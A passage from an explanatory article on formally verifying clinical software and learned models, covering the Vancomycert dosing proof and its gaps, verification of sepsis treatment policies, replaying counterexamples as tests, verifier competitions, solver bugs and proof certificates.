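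The exponentials are generally irrational numbers, which the solver cannot represent, so the specification replaces each with a slightly higher or lower value. These replacements must overestimate p. When kₐ is greater than kₑ, as here, the first exponential must be rounded up and the second down. When kₐ is smaller, both the fraction in front and the difference are negative, so the first must be rounded down and the second up. The main text of *Vancomycert* swaps these cases, but the full specification in its appendix is correct. To three decimal places, correct rounding gives 0.775 and 0.077 and allows at most 515.8 mg. Rounding in the wrong directions gives 0.774 and 0.078 and allows 517.2 mg, which is over the true limit.

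A language called Vehicle translates the specification into queries for Marabou. Marabou searched for a patient within the permitted ranges for whom the network proposes too much, and found none. It used a slightly altered condition because its search cannot handle strict inequalities.

### From one dose to any number

Marabou's result concerns a single decision. Vehicle passes this result, without a certificate, to the proof assistant Rocq, where the researchers prove by induction that the condition holds for any number of doses.

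For the first dose, the condition keeps the peak below the limit. Suppose the concentration has stayed below the limit up to some later dose. The theorem requires doses to be at least t* apart, so all earlier doses have passed their peaks by then, and their combined concentration can only fall from its current value c. The new dose adds at most the limit minus c, so the total stays below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

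The requirement on the interval is easy to meet in the example, where the peak comes after 2.56 hours and the next dose after 12. It can fail for a drug that the body absorbs slowly. With kₐ = 0.05 and kₑ = 0.1 per hour, the peak comes after 13.9 hours. The previous dose would then still be raising the concentration when the patient received the next one, so the theorem would not apply.

The induction does not depend on the doses coming from a neural network. A rule layer that capped every proposed dose at (limit − c)/p would meet the condition with any network, without Marabou. For this rule, the cap seems the better safeguard because it is one line of arithmetic and still works after the network is retrained. Exact encoding also shows that the network never proposes an overdose within the verified ranges, so the cap would never have to change a dose in those ranges. It is more useful where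 the rule layer has no simple formula for identifying safe actions.

### Drug already in the blood

The theorem is meant to cover patients who start with any concentration up to the limit, but as printed it does not fully do so. Although the starting concentration determines the first dose, the theorem bounds only the sum of the contributions from the doses given, which leaves out the drug already present at the start. The network also receives this sum as its input for every later dose.

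The example shows that this matters. Suppose that a network always proposes the largest dose the condition allows:

| | Concentration in the theorem | Concentration in the patient |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.0 mg/L (sets the first dose only) | 12.0 mg/L |
| 12 hours after a dose of 516.6 mg | 3.5 mg/L | 7.1 mg/L |
| Peak after a second dose of 1,068 mg | 19.2 mg/L | 22.1 mg/L |

The second dose is so large because the network receives 3.5 mg/L instead of 7.1. The theorem correctly shows that the sum it uses stays below 20, but the patient's concentration still reaches 20 or more.

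A hospital could avoid this error by measuring the concentration before each dose, because a blood test detects all of the drug. The theorem should also be easy to repair by adding the term c · e^(−kₑt) for the initial drug to the sum. The same induction then works, provided that the patient has finished absorbing that drug. Without the repair, the theorem guarantees safety only for patients who start with none of the drug in their blood.

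### Which patients the equations describe

The other limits of *Vancomycert* come from its model of the patient. It treats the body as one compartment, while more accurate models of vancomycin use several. The proof also assumes that patients swallow the drug and absorb it into the blood. Hospitals give vancomycin into a vein for serious infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The proof would need a different equation for an infusion.

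The volume V also varies between patients. The simulation that produced the training data adjusts it for age and weight, but the proof uses one fixed value because a volume that changed with the inputs would make the condition non-linear. Suppose the proof uses 50 litres and a patient with no drug in the blood has a volume of only 40. The condition allows a first dose of about 1,292 mg, which would raise this patient's drug concentration to 25 mg/L. The specification accepts V as a parameter, so a hospital could run Marabou again with a value for each patient.

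A patient who recovers may also leave the verified ranges. The proof covers white-cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, and a healthy adult can easily have 6,000. The network's dose for such a patient is unverified, so the surrounding software should not use the network outside these ranges.

The researchers built the network only to demonstrate the method, so they did not evaluate how well it treats infections. The theorem sets no lower limit on the concentration, so a network that gave every patient almost no drug would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated.

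### Replacing the model with something simpler

The third method verifies a substitute for the learned model, and sometimes the substitute gives exactly the same answers as the original. In *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) convert a Bayesian network, a graph of probabilities that can link, for example, symptoms to a disease, into a decision diagram and then into a Boolean formula. The formula reproduces the network's yes/no answer at a chosen threshold, typically a probability of 0.5, but not the probability itself, so patients at 0.51 and 0.99 get the same answer.

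One of their checks tests whether the answer changes at most once as a measurement rises. It uses three copies of the model, for a low, a middle and a high value. The solver searches for a case in which only the middle value gets a different answer. In a sepsis alarm, such a case might be a patient for whom the alarm sounds at a heart rate of 120 but not at 100 or 140.

An equally exact stand-in for a language model is unlikely. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* explores using weighted automata, which are finite-state machines with a number attached to each transition. A proof about such an automaton applies to the language model only if someone also bounds how far the two can differ, and that bound must again cover all possible texts. A hospital could avoid this problem by using the automaton instead of the language model, if it is accurate enough.

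Another option is to simplify the patient model instead. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) verifies a neural network that chooses treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient model is an existing benchmark that groups the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients into 716 typical conditions, each with 47 measurements. At each step, the network picks one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

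The tool, COOL-MC, runs the network on each of the 716 conditions that a patient can reach and records the choice, without encoding the network's four layers of 512 units. The resulting table matches the network exactly for those conditions but doesn't cover patients whose conditions fall between them. The method also assumes that each choice depends only on the current condition. If a rule or a treatment depended on the past, the state would need extra variables, as with "owed", and the table would grow.

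### What a probability adds

A yes-or-no query is of little use for a goal such as survival, because some patients with sepsis die whatever the treatment. COOL-MC uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely an outcome is. The patient model gives a probability for each transition, and Gross illustrates the format with a tiny example. Treatment A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. Treatment B leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. From the second state, 80 per cent of patients survive. The chances of survival are therefore

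- 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 with treatment A
- 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 with treatment B.

An SMT query to check whether the patient can die would return "satisfiable" for both treatments, with a trace that ends in death, but it would not show that one treatment is far better.

Repeating the calculation over every possible policy for choosing treatments gives bounds on the results. In the sepsis model, every policy gives a survival probability between 0.633 and 0.8751. Under any policy, at least 44 per cent of patients will reach a state in the top quarter of organ-failure scores, so a rule forbidding such states would fail however good the network was. A hospital can use these bounds to check whether a rule is achievable before attributing a violation to the network.

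Calculating survival probabilities also requires a more detailed patient model than a yes-or-no proof does, because the result depends on how likely each transition is, not only on which transitions are possible. The sepsis figures come from one database of patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and clinical practice has changed since. They are also averages over all admissions, so they could look good even if results were poor for a small group. The benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

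When a model has too many states to check exhaustively, or includes continuous quantities, researchers often use simulated traces to estimate the probability that a rule holds. Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, designed controllers for an artificial pancreas and other systems. They used quick simulations to propose a controller, then used a method based on an SMT solver to compute a confidence interval for the probability that it was safe. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a tool that evaluates temporal rules on random samples, with an insulin pump among its test cases. By its formula, about 18,450 samples are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point, with a 5 per cent chance of a larger error. Even if an estimate of 99.9 per cent were exactly right,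 one course of treatment in a thousand would break the rule.

The trained sepsis network reached a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in the model. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the network first learned to copy an optimal policy that the model checker had computed, and during further training the software replaced every suboptimal choice with an optimal one.

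Gross then examined which measurements the network relied on. One test shuffled a single measurement between conditions to see whether the choice of treatment changed. Another disconnected a measurement from the network and recalculated survival. Both showed that the network relied heavily on the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, which was the most important input in 93.4 per cent of states. The network seems to have learned to continue or adjust the last dose, largely regardless of how the patient was doing. Because there were only 716 conditions, it may also have used the previous dose as a label for each one.

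This works in the benchmark because past doses are correlated with the patient's condition. That correlation may not hold in a real ward, for example when a patient arrives from another hospital and the record shows no earlier fluids. The network could then withhold treatment from someone who urgently needs it, and this risk would not be visible in the survival figure of 0.8751.

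## Generating, replaying and using counterexamples

A counterexample proves that the model breaks the rule. The executable software may behave differently, so the next step is to replay the counterexample on it.

### From a list of values to a test

Take the earlier lactate example, in which a high result at 01:01 misses its six-hour deadline because the job at 06:00 orders tests only for results at least five hours old. Turning this counterexample into a test takes six steps:

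1. **Extract the values.** The solver's output is a list such as "e1 = high, now1 = 61, e2 = edit, now2 = 97, e3 = job, now3 = 120", with an event and a time for each step.
2. **Make them readable.** A small program converts the list into a timeline, in which minute 61 becomes 01:01. It should also mark values that make no difference. If the model includes the patient's weight, the solver has to pick one, and a clinician who reads "3 kg" may waste time looking for its significance.
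3. **Shorten the trace.** Remove one event at a time, and leave it out if the violation remains. Here the edited note can go. The job at 04:00 must stay because the software never skips a job, so each shortened trace must still satisfy the transition relation.
4. **Run it.** A test harness sets the software's clock and feeds in the outside events, and the unchanged software does the rest.
5. **Compare the states.** After each event, compare the software's variables with the model's. The first difference is the place to start looking for an error.
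6. **Keep the test.** Add it to the regression tests, which developers run again after every change. It should supply only the outside events and check the rule itself, because the repaired software will no longer go through the old states.

Suppose that the software, unlike the model, ignores minutes when it calculates the age of a result. The replay then looks like this:

| Time | Event | Age in model | Age in software | Test ordered in model | Test ordered in software |
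|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:01 | High lactate | 0 min | 0 h | no | no |
| 02:00 | Job | 59 min | 1 h | no | no |
| 04:00 | Job | 179 min | 3 h | no | no |
| 06:00 | Job | 299 min | 5 h | no | yes |

The violation does not occur in the replay because the software ignores minutes when it calculates ages and the model does not. The two ages already differ at 02:00, four hours before the difference affects an order. If the model is changed to ignore minutes as well, the solver can prove the rule. Results from 01:00 to 01:59 are followed by a test at 06:00, and those from 02:00 to 02:59 by a test at 08:00. The same pattern continues through the day, so nobody waits more than six hours.

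Shortening a counterexample also makes a replay more likely to succeed. SoSy-Lab's *Publications about Witness-Based Validation* summarises an experiment on violations reported in a 2023 software verification contest. Cutting each violation's description down to the facts relevant to the fault allowed other tools to confirm violations they could not confirm before.

*Tests from Witnesses* (Beyer, Dangl and colleagues, 2018) automates the replay of counterexamples for C programs. Its tools turn a verifier's description of a violation into a test harness, compile it with the unchanged program and run the result. One example program calculates the mean of two one-byte numbers. For 2 and 254, the sum wraps round to 0, so the program gives a mean of 0. In an experiment with 21 verifiers, the tests reproduced the violation for 10,080 of 18,966 descriptions. Some of the other descriptions were too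 vague to produce a useful test, so a failed replay did not always mean a false alarm. For instance, "the sum is 0" covers 256 pairs of inputs, including 0 and 0, which cause no error.

A list of input values can also be ambiguous. Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz (2026) point out in *Testing in Formal Verification via Witness Generation (Empirical Evaluation)* that a test case gives the order of the inputs but not where the program uses them. If a later version of the program reads an extra input, every value from that point on goes to the wrong input. A clinical regression test should therefore attach each value to a named event and a time.

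### When the replay gives a different result

A replay can turn out in several ways, each of which calls for a different repair:

| Result | Repair |
|---|---|
| The software breaks the rule as predicted | Fix the software, then repeat both the query and the replay |
| The software and the model go through different states | Correct the encoding |
| The software breaks the rule, but no such patient can exist | Add the missing constraint to the patient model |
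| The result depends on rounding or exact timing | Use the same units and event order in both, or look for a violation further from the limit |
| The learned model gives a different output | Replay the recorded output, and test separately how often the model gives it |

A confirmed violation can reveal a fault in the rule rather than the software. For example, if the patient in the lactate trace died at 03:00, the rule needs an exception.

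Counterexamples often describe impossible patients when the patient model is very general. *Automated Closed-Loop Model Checking of Implantable Pacemakers using Abstraction Trees* (Jiang, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) describes a heart model that can send a pacemaker any sequence of signals. A rule that holds with this model holds for every heart, but some of the counterexamples found with it are sequences that no heart could produce.

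Other counterexamples are ambiguous. In one, the pacemaker repeatedly senses a beat in the upper chambers of the heart and then stimulates the lower ones. This is correct if the heart's own rhythm starts each beat. But the same signals occur when each stimulated beat travels back to the upper chambers, where the pacemaker senses it as a new beat and stimulates again, which keeps the heart beating too fast. Adding the signal's direction of travel to the heart model made it possible to distinguish the two cases. Jiang and colleagues then partly automated this refinement by arranging heart models in a tree, from general to specific. The model checker follows a violation down the tree as far as it persists, and a physician judges the most specific version.

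Constraints that exclude impossible patients need care, because the software receives patient records, which can contain errors. Nobody has a diastolic pressure above their systolic pressure, but a nurse can type the two numbers in the wrong order. If such a record can reach the rules, the software should reject it, and the model should continue to allow such records until the software does.

Rounding can hide a real fault. Suppose the software must block any dose that brings the day's total to 0.6 mg, but the code blocks only totals above 0.6. The solver uses exact arithmetic and returns doses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 mg as a counterexample. But ordinary floating-point arithmetic adds these up to 0.6000000000000001, so the software blocks the last dose and the replay doesn't reproduce the fault. A single dose of 0.6 mg exposes it. Storing doses as whole micrograms in both the model and the software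 avoids the problem.

Neural networks are especially prone to such differences because they add up so many numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that ONNX, a common file format for networks, does not specify the order of arithmetic operations, so a network's results can vary between platforms. Similar differences can arise when two events fall in the same minute, because the formal model may allow either order while the software always processes one kind of event first.

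Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. In an experiment by Hall and Eiers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same 65 questions in four runs, with the same initial prompt and the randomness setting at zero. The number of correct first answers still ranged from 30 to 35.

If the query allowed the model to produce any output, the test harness should supply the output from the counterexample instead of calling the model. This tests whether the rule layer handles that output safely, but not whether the model ever produces it. Running the model once is not enough to find out, because a model that gives a dangerous answer once in 200 runs will usually pass.

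### What to hold fixed

A replay is informative only if the software runs under the conditions that the counterexample describes. Each test therefore needs a record of the following:

| What to pin | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Rule version, including priorities and local settings | Someone has changed a threshold, and the violation disappears although the original fault is still there |
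| Model version, prompt and settings | The supplier has updated the model under the same name |
| Random seed | A component that uses random numbers takes a different path |
| Input time stamps and the software's clock | The software calculates a different age for the patient or a result |
| Software libraries and hardware | A sum close to a threshold is rounded differently |

A test that replays a counterexample has to set the clock, which is easy to forget. Suppose the counterexample concerns a 22-day-old infant, and the test stores a date of birth that the software compares with today's date. When the test runs a month later, the infant will be 52 days old. After another ten days, a guideline that ends at 60 days will no longer apply, and the test will pass without checking anything. Late entries need two time stamps, one for when the event happened and one for when it was entered in the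 record.

A seed is enough to replay a component only if the component always produces the same output from that seed. For a hosted language model, it is safer to store the output itself. In *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, the benchmark derives the seeds for its test cases from a fixed calculation, and the researchers archived the language models' answers to each case.

### Planted errors in three guideline encodings

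The three guideline encodings in *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* show what a counterexample can reveal about a transcription error. The researchers planted one error in a copy of each encoding. They left out the neutrophil count for feverish infants, wrote "and" instead of "or" between the limits of 160 and 110 for severe high blood pressure in pregnancy, and left out the diastolic limit of 110 for alteplase.

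For the infants, the solver had to cover 53 ages and five yes/no markers (temperature, C-reactive protein, neutrophil count, procalcitonin and the urine test), which gives 53 × 2⁵ = 1,696 combinations. A separate rule admits every infant aged 21 days or younger, so the missing neutrophil count can matter only from 22 days, the age in the solver's counterexample. The faulty rules wrongly send an infant home only if the neutrophil count is the sole abnormal marker, which is one combination for each age from 22 to 60 days, or 39 in all.

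These 39 make up 2.3 per cent of the combinations, so a thousand random tests would almost certainly find one. A program could also try all 1,696. The example therefore shows what a useful counterexample looks like, but it does not show that a solver is needed to find one.

The compact encoding represents each marker as a yes or a no, so the proof does not cover the code that compares laboratory values with their limits. In the guideline, a procalcitonin level is high-risk at or above 0.5 ng/mL, while a neutrophil count is high-risk only above 4,000. If a programmer wrote "above" for both, the proof would still succeed, but the software would send home an infant with a procalcitonin level of exactly 0.5 ng/mL.

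In the pregnancy example, a tester who tried only a typical severe case, such as 180/120, would miss the "and", because both readings exceed their limits. The counterexample is a pressure such as 170/100, where only the systolic reading exceeds its limit. The guidance concerns sustained severe pressure, so a temporal version of the rule would also need to specify how long the pressure must stay high. A counterexample would then be a series of timed readings, and a replay would have to reproduce the intervals between them.

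For alteplase, a pressure of 150/115 reveals the missing diastolic limit, but 150/110 makes a better regression test because it also fails if someone restores the limit as "above 110" instead of "at or above 110". Developers can get such a test by having the solver find the violation with the lowest diastolic pressure.

Transcription errors of this kind matter more now that language models convert guidelines into code. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), the coding assistants GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the guideline rules. The researchers reviewed the code and compared it with the guidelines, but state that this is not independent clinical validation. For *MedGuideX* (2026), Shen, Cao and colleagues generated 2,793 executable functions from guidelines to train a medical language model. Their checks included running each function on a sample of inputs, which can fail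 to reveal a missing criterion if that criterion rarely changes the result. A solver could search all the inputs for such errors, but someone would need to write the safety rule separately from the code, because a model that wrote both could leave the same criterion out of each.

### Counterexamples as feedback for a language model

Counterexamples can also help a language model correct its answers. Hall and Eiers tested this with their 65 questions about the dialysis machine whose requirements they had audited. Each question describes a state of the machine and asks which actions are mandatory. For example, if the dialysis fluid reaches 43 °C during start-up, the machine must disconnect the blood filter from the fluid, switch to bypass mode and sound an alarm. In 21 of the questions, no action was mandatory.

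The model marked each possible action as true or false. The solver then looked for a state that fitted the question and met all the formal requirements but contradicted the answer. If there was none, the answer counted as correct. Otherwise the model had up to five more attempts. The four runs differed only in the feedback it received:

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Correct at first | Correct in the end |
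|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| A general message that the answer was rejected | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 46.2% | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% |

With the counterexample, the model ended up with 64 correct answers, compared with 52 when it saw only the requirements. (The paper also reports that the requirements alone repaired 59.4 per cent of rejected answers. Its accuracy figures imply 22 of 35, or 63 per cent.)

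Part of this gain may come from the prompt revealing the answer. Along with the counterexample, the prompt lists the points where the counterexample conflicts with the previous answer. Every action is either true or false, so a model that is shown which action is wrong can correct it by switching the value. This is fine if the aim is to correct that answer, but it makes the gain weak evidence that the model understood its mistake.

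In this experiment, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the formal model of the requirements. If that model is wrong, the same feedback can turn a right answer into a wrong one. For instance, the rewritten anticoagulant requirement no longer allows the pump to deliver a set volume. If the formal model included that version, the solver could reject a correct answer about a set volume and supply counterexamples until the language model changed it.

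### How contests check a claimed violation

Contests between verification tools depend on replay because the organisers usually do not know the right answers. In the annual contest for neural network verifiers, a tool that reports a violation must provide the input that causes it. The organisers run the network on that input and ignore the output the tool reported. If two tools disagree, the one claiming a violation counts as correct only if its counterexample passes this check. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

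Running the network did not settle every case, because some counterexamples broke the rule on one type of hardware but not on another. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report this in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. They therefore scored the results twice, first with no tolerance when checking for a violation and then with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, 433 "holds" verdicts in the main part of the contest changed from correct to incorrect, 382 of them from a single tool, presumably because counterexamples that had narrowly failed now counted as valid.

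Allowing a tolerance changes the rule being checked, so one tool may correctly prove that the original rule holds while another correctly finds a violation of the relaxed rule. For the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues therefore required each counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. They ran each network with fixed versions of the software on an ordinary processor. If the output broke the rule only when they allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but they could not use its counterexample to mark another tool's "holds" result as wrong.

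A hospital could treat borderline replays in a similar way. A dose that exceeds its limit by a billionth of a milligram on one computer is no danger to the patient, but it may still be worth investigating because the same code could have a larger error nearby.

### Why replay cannot confirm that a rule holds

A single trace is enough to refute a rule, so replaying that trace can confirm a violation. A "holds" verdict applies to every trace and comes with no trace to replay. Even a million traces without a violation would not confirm the verdict, since the next might contain one.

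The Waymark verifier replayed every counterexample it found, but this did not expose a timeout that it wrongly reported as "holds", because there was no counterexample to replay. The researchers caught the error because they had established the right answers independently. The neural network contest includes a set of problems for catching such errors. Kaulen and colleagues describe 100 of them, built from logical formulas whose answers are known in advance. Half have a violation and half do not.

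When nobody knows whether a rule holds, a "holds" verdict needs evidence that another program can check. *MetaVal* (Beyer and Spiessl, 2020) describes correctness witnesses, which contain important parts of a proof in a format that other tools can read. For the follow-up tracker, such a witness could contain the invariant "owed implies open and not confirmed", which a different solver could check. The neural network contest does not yet require proofs for "holds" verdicts, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

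## What a verdict of "safe" covers and how it can be wrong

A "holds" verdict is the conclusion of an argument with several premises, and the solver checks only part of that argument. In full, the guarantee is that if

- the model matches the software,
- the inputs match the patient,
- the encoding is faithful to the model and the rule,
- the solver is correct, and
- the rule expresses what clinicians mean,

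then no trace within the claimed scope breaks the rule. The scope might be ten visits, or adults who weigh 50 to 100 kg. If one of the conditions fails, the software may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives a reason to believe it.

### Models that allow too much or too little

No model matches its software exactly, and what a verdict covers depends on the direction of the mismatch. An over-approximation allows every trace that the software can produce, plus some that it cannot. If none of the model's traces breaks the rule, none of the software's does either, but the model can raise false alarms, as with the pacemaker signals that no heart could produce. An under-approximation leaves out some of the software's traces. The violations it contains are real, but a "holds" verdict does not cover the missing traces.

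| Simplification | Direction | Answer to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| The learned model may give any output | Over | "Violated" |
| Any event may follow any other | Over | "Violated" |
| Time advances in whole hours | Under | "Holds" |
| Laboratory values stay within a plausible range | Under | "Holds" |
| Every signed order reaches its destination | Under | "Holds" |

The problem in the last row would have hidden the VA's lost orders. One way to test for it is to take logs from the real software and use the solver to check whether the model allows each one. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for a log, the model is missing something the software does. This test can't reveal behaviour that has never appeared in a log.

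In the extreme case, two of the model's assumptions contradict each other, so the model has no traces and every rule holds. One can detect this by removing the condition Bad from the query and checking whether the rest is satisfiable.

Many models include some behaviour the software can't produce and omit some that it can, so neither a "safe" nor an "unsafe" verdict carries over to the software. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore proposes proofs in two parts. One part shows that the rule holds for a simplified network, and the other shows that the simplified network over-approximates the original.

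Some solvers simplify the query. dReal, which handles the exponentials in drug models, searches for a solution to a slightly weakened query. *LLM2Cert* (2026) explains that an "unsat" result from dReal still rules out every counterexample, but a "delta-sat" result is inconclusive because the original query may have no solution.

The safe direction of error also depends on the rule. For an upper limit on vancomycin concentration, overestimating how much each milligram raises the concentration is safe. For a rule that keeps the concentration above an effective minimum, the same overestimate could hide a violation.

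A claimed safety margin may not exist. *Vancomycert* describes its total over all doses as an overestimate, on the grounds that the body clears the drug faster at higher concentrations. But its equations already make clearance proportional to concentration, so the contributions of separate doses add up exactly. The total therefore leaves no margin for a patient who clears the drug more slowly than the model assumes.

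### Readings that do not match the patient

A proof about the rule layer starts from the values that sensors and records supply, and those values can be wrong. *Robust Monitoring for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Finkbeiner, Keller and colleagues, describes a simplified monitor for an artificial pancreas. The monitor ignores any glucose reading of 300 mg/dL or more and keeps the last accepted value. It raises an alarm if the accepted value is above 120 or below 60. It uses 90 at the start, when there is no earlier value.

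The filter removes faulty spikes, but it can also hide a real one. If a patient's glucose is 320 when the monitor starts, the accepted value is 90, and no alarm sounds until a reading falls below 300. A solver would correctly prove that the alarm sounds whenever the accepted value exceeds 120, but that proof doesn't cover the patient's actual glucose.

Finkbeiner and colleagues propose a check that uses two copies of the monitor, much like the check for missing values. The readings in the two copies may differ by a small total amount, and the solver looks for the largest difference in output this can cause. In the example, a small difference in readings can cause a large difference in the accepted value at the filter's threshold. A reading of 299 passes, while 301 is replaced by the previous value, perhaps 90, so a difference of 2 becomes a difference of 209. This contradicts their initial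 argument that the accepted value never changes by more than the reading does, though they later acknowledge that the threshold matters for the analysis. For a more complex pancreas monitor, the solver took at most 100 seconds.

Such a query shows how much harm a small measurement error could do. It cannot show whether a particular reading is wrong.

### Encodings that change the question

For the Vancomycert team, the problem was a single symbol. Their condition is that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose must be *at most* the limit. A violation is therefore a total *strictly above* the limit, but the network solver Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities. The query instead asks for a total at or above the limit. A patient who is already at the limit satisfies this even with a dose of zero, so Marabou would report a violation for every network. (The paper calls the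 replacement unsound, but for this query it can only cause false alarms.)

The team solved this by splitting the condition in two and strengthening it:

- Up to 99 per cent of the limit, the total must stay strictly below the limit.
- From 99 to 100 per cent, the proposed dose must be smaller than a tiny threshold, and any dose that small counts as zero.

With a limit of 20 mg/L, the second part applies from 19.8 mg/L. A proof in Rocq shows that the two parts together are sufficient. But the exported network never outputs a dose of exactly zero, so the repair adds the assumption that the surrounding software withholds doses below the threshold. The printed specification also sets no upper bound on the threshold. If someone entered 500 mg by mistake, Marabou would accept a network that outputs a dose of 499 mg for a patient at the limit.

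The solver can also check a different question from the one it was sent. Philipp (2026) reports in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that Sundance, a new solver for program verification, ignored "pop", the SMT-LIB command that withdraws earlier assertions.

Verifiers that raise the bound step by step often depend on this command to withdraw old assertions. For the follow-up tracker with the faulty clean-up, the query with four events is unsatisfiable. The verifier then withdraws the assertion that one of the first five states is bad, and checks whether the sixth is bad. If the solver keeps the old assertion, the contradiction remains and the query with five events is also reported as "unsatisfiable". The verifier then misses the violation at the fifth event and every later one.

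When an encoding is complicated, researchers can prove it correct. Wang and Abdulaziz did this for their translation of timed actions into automata, and in the process closed gaps in earlier handwritten proofs. For simpler rule layers, comparing the encoding with the software on many small cases is usually enough.

### Bugs in solvers

Solvers are large programs that change often, and some of their "unsat" answers are wrong. Philipp found such an error in how Z3 handles finite sets. The formula requires that a set B contain only numbers from 0 to 3, that it contain 0, and that the union of B with itself have four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies the formula, yet Z3 in its default configuration returned "unsat" in every version he tried. A verifier that represented a patient's drugs as a finite set could therefore miss a violation, but the tracker's queries do not use finite sets.

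He reported this and other defects on 18 November 2026. Z3's maintainers closed all three of his reports within three days, two of them with a fix. The defects included wrong "unsat" answers to problems with integer division, which occurred only under two settings that are off by default.

Fuzzing finds many such bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs. *Once4All* (2025) reports 45 solver bugs, of which developers confirmed 43. Four were soundness bugs, three in Z3 and one in cvc5, another widely used solver. Six others made a solver return values that do not satisfy the formula, which replay would expose. Three of the Z3 bugs had been there for more than six years. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) reports 135 bugs found over six months in 27 programs, including both solvers.

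Fuzzers deliberately produce strange formulas, whereas most clinical rule layers need only yes/no values, categories and simple arithmetic, which solvers have handled for decades. A wrong "unsat" on such a query is probably much less likely than a mistake in the rule, but it is much harder to notice because there is no counterexample to inspect.

### Verifiers for neural networks

Tools that verify neural networks are younger and make more errors. In the main part of the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result for eight of the 13 tools. The winner solved 3,164 problems and had one incorrect result. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, including 86 on a benchmark with two text classifiers, one of them trained on medical text. The counts include violations reported without a valid counterexample, so not all of the incorrect results were false "holds" verdicts.

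*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that even a verifier without bugs can mislead, because its proof ignores the computer's rounding. Suppose a network adds 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³, in that order, and an alarm sounds if the total is at least 1. The exact total is 1, so a verifier can prove that the alarm sounds. In standard double-precision arithmetic, however, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so the computed total is 0 and the alarm does not sound. If the computer adds the 1 last, the total is 1 and the alarm sounds.

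Few clinical networks contain numbers of this size, but smaller rounding errors can still push a result across a nearby threshold. One remedy is to prove the rule with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. Another is to have the rule layer check the dose the computer actually calculated.

Researchers plant violations in networks to expose verifiers that wrongly report "holds". *SoundnessBench* (2024) plants 206 counterexamples in 26 networks by training them to give wrong answers at these points and right answers almost everywhere else. The counterexamples need to be hard to find because many verifiers start with a quick search for one. If that search succeeds, the part of the tool that constructs proofs never runs and so isn't tested. Every problem in the version used in the 2025 contest had a violation, so Kaulen and colleagues treat any "holds" verdict on these problems as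 a likely bug.

### Certificates for "no violation"

A certificate is evidence that an "unsatisfiable" answer is correct, in a form that a simple program can check. For the repaired lactate job, the certificate can be very short, because adding the three inequalities that describe a violation gives a contradiction.

The certificate is the list (1, 1, 1), which tells the checker to take each inequality once and add them up. The checker gets the contradiction 0 ≤ −2 and accepts the certificate. It does not matter how the solver found the list, or whether the solver has bugs elsewhere. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes such lists for neural networks, with exact fractions as multipliers to avoid rounding errors. For formulas over yes/no variables, a certificate lists intermediate conclusions and the earlier statements from which each follows.

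In Vancomycert, Rocq takes Marabou's result as an axiom, meaning that it accepts the result without proof. If Marabou had missed a case where a patient gets too much of the drug, Rocq would still accept the theorem. The paper names this as a limitation.

Marabou can produce proofs, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect the check as well. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), researchers have since built the first proof checker for neural networks that is itself proved correct, but languages such as Vehicle still need to incorporate such checkers. *PICID* (2025) describes a network verifier whose proofs go to Carcara, an existing proof checker for SMT solvers. Carcara uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than the verifier, but nobody has formally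 verified it.

Proof size is another obstacle. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs for neural networks as extremely large. The paper's best method removes 37 to 82 per cent of a proof but makes the verifier 7 to 20 per cent slower.

For SMT solvers, certificates are closer to routine use. *Lean-SMT* (2025) tested a checker that relies only on the small core of the proof assistant Lean. The checker confirmed 71 per cent of 21,595 proofs from cvc5. A conventional checker, Ethos, confirmed 98 per cent, but its users must also trust a separate description of the proof rules.

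Philipp extended Z3 to write certificates and had AI agents build verified checkers for them. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 queries that arose in verifying 20 software packages, which took about as long as the original verification. However, he developed the format for this kind of code, and the checkers read only the part of SMT-LIB that such code needs. Anyone building a clinical verifier would probably have to adapt them.

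Checkers can fail too. Philipp found that one, lrat-check, accepted a "proof" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable, even though the decisive step had no justification. Another, drat-trim, read "-010" as −8 instead of −10 because it took the leading zero to mean base eight. The certificates from Sundance were valid, but they proved a statement about the wrong formula, so a checker has to read the original query itself and not rely on the solver's version.

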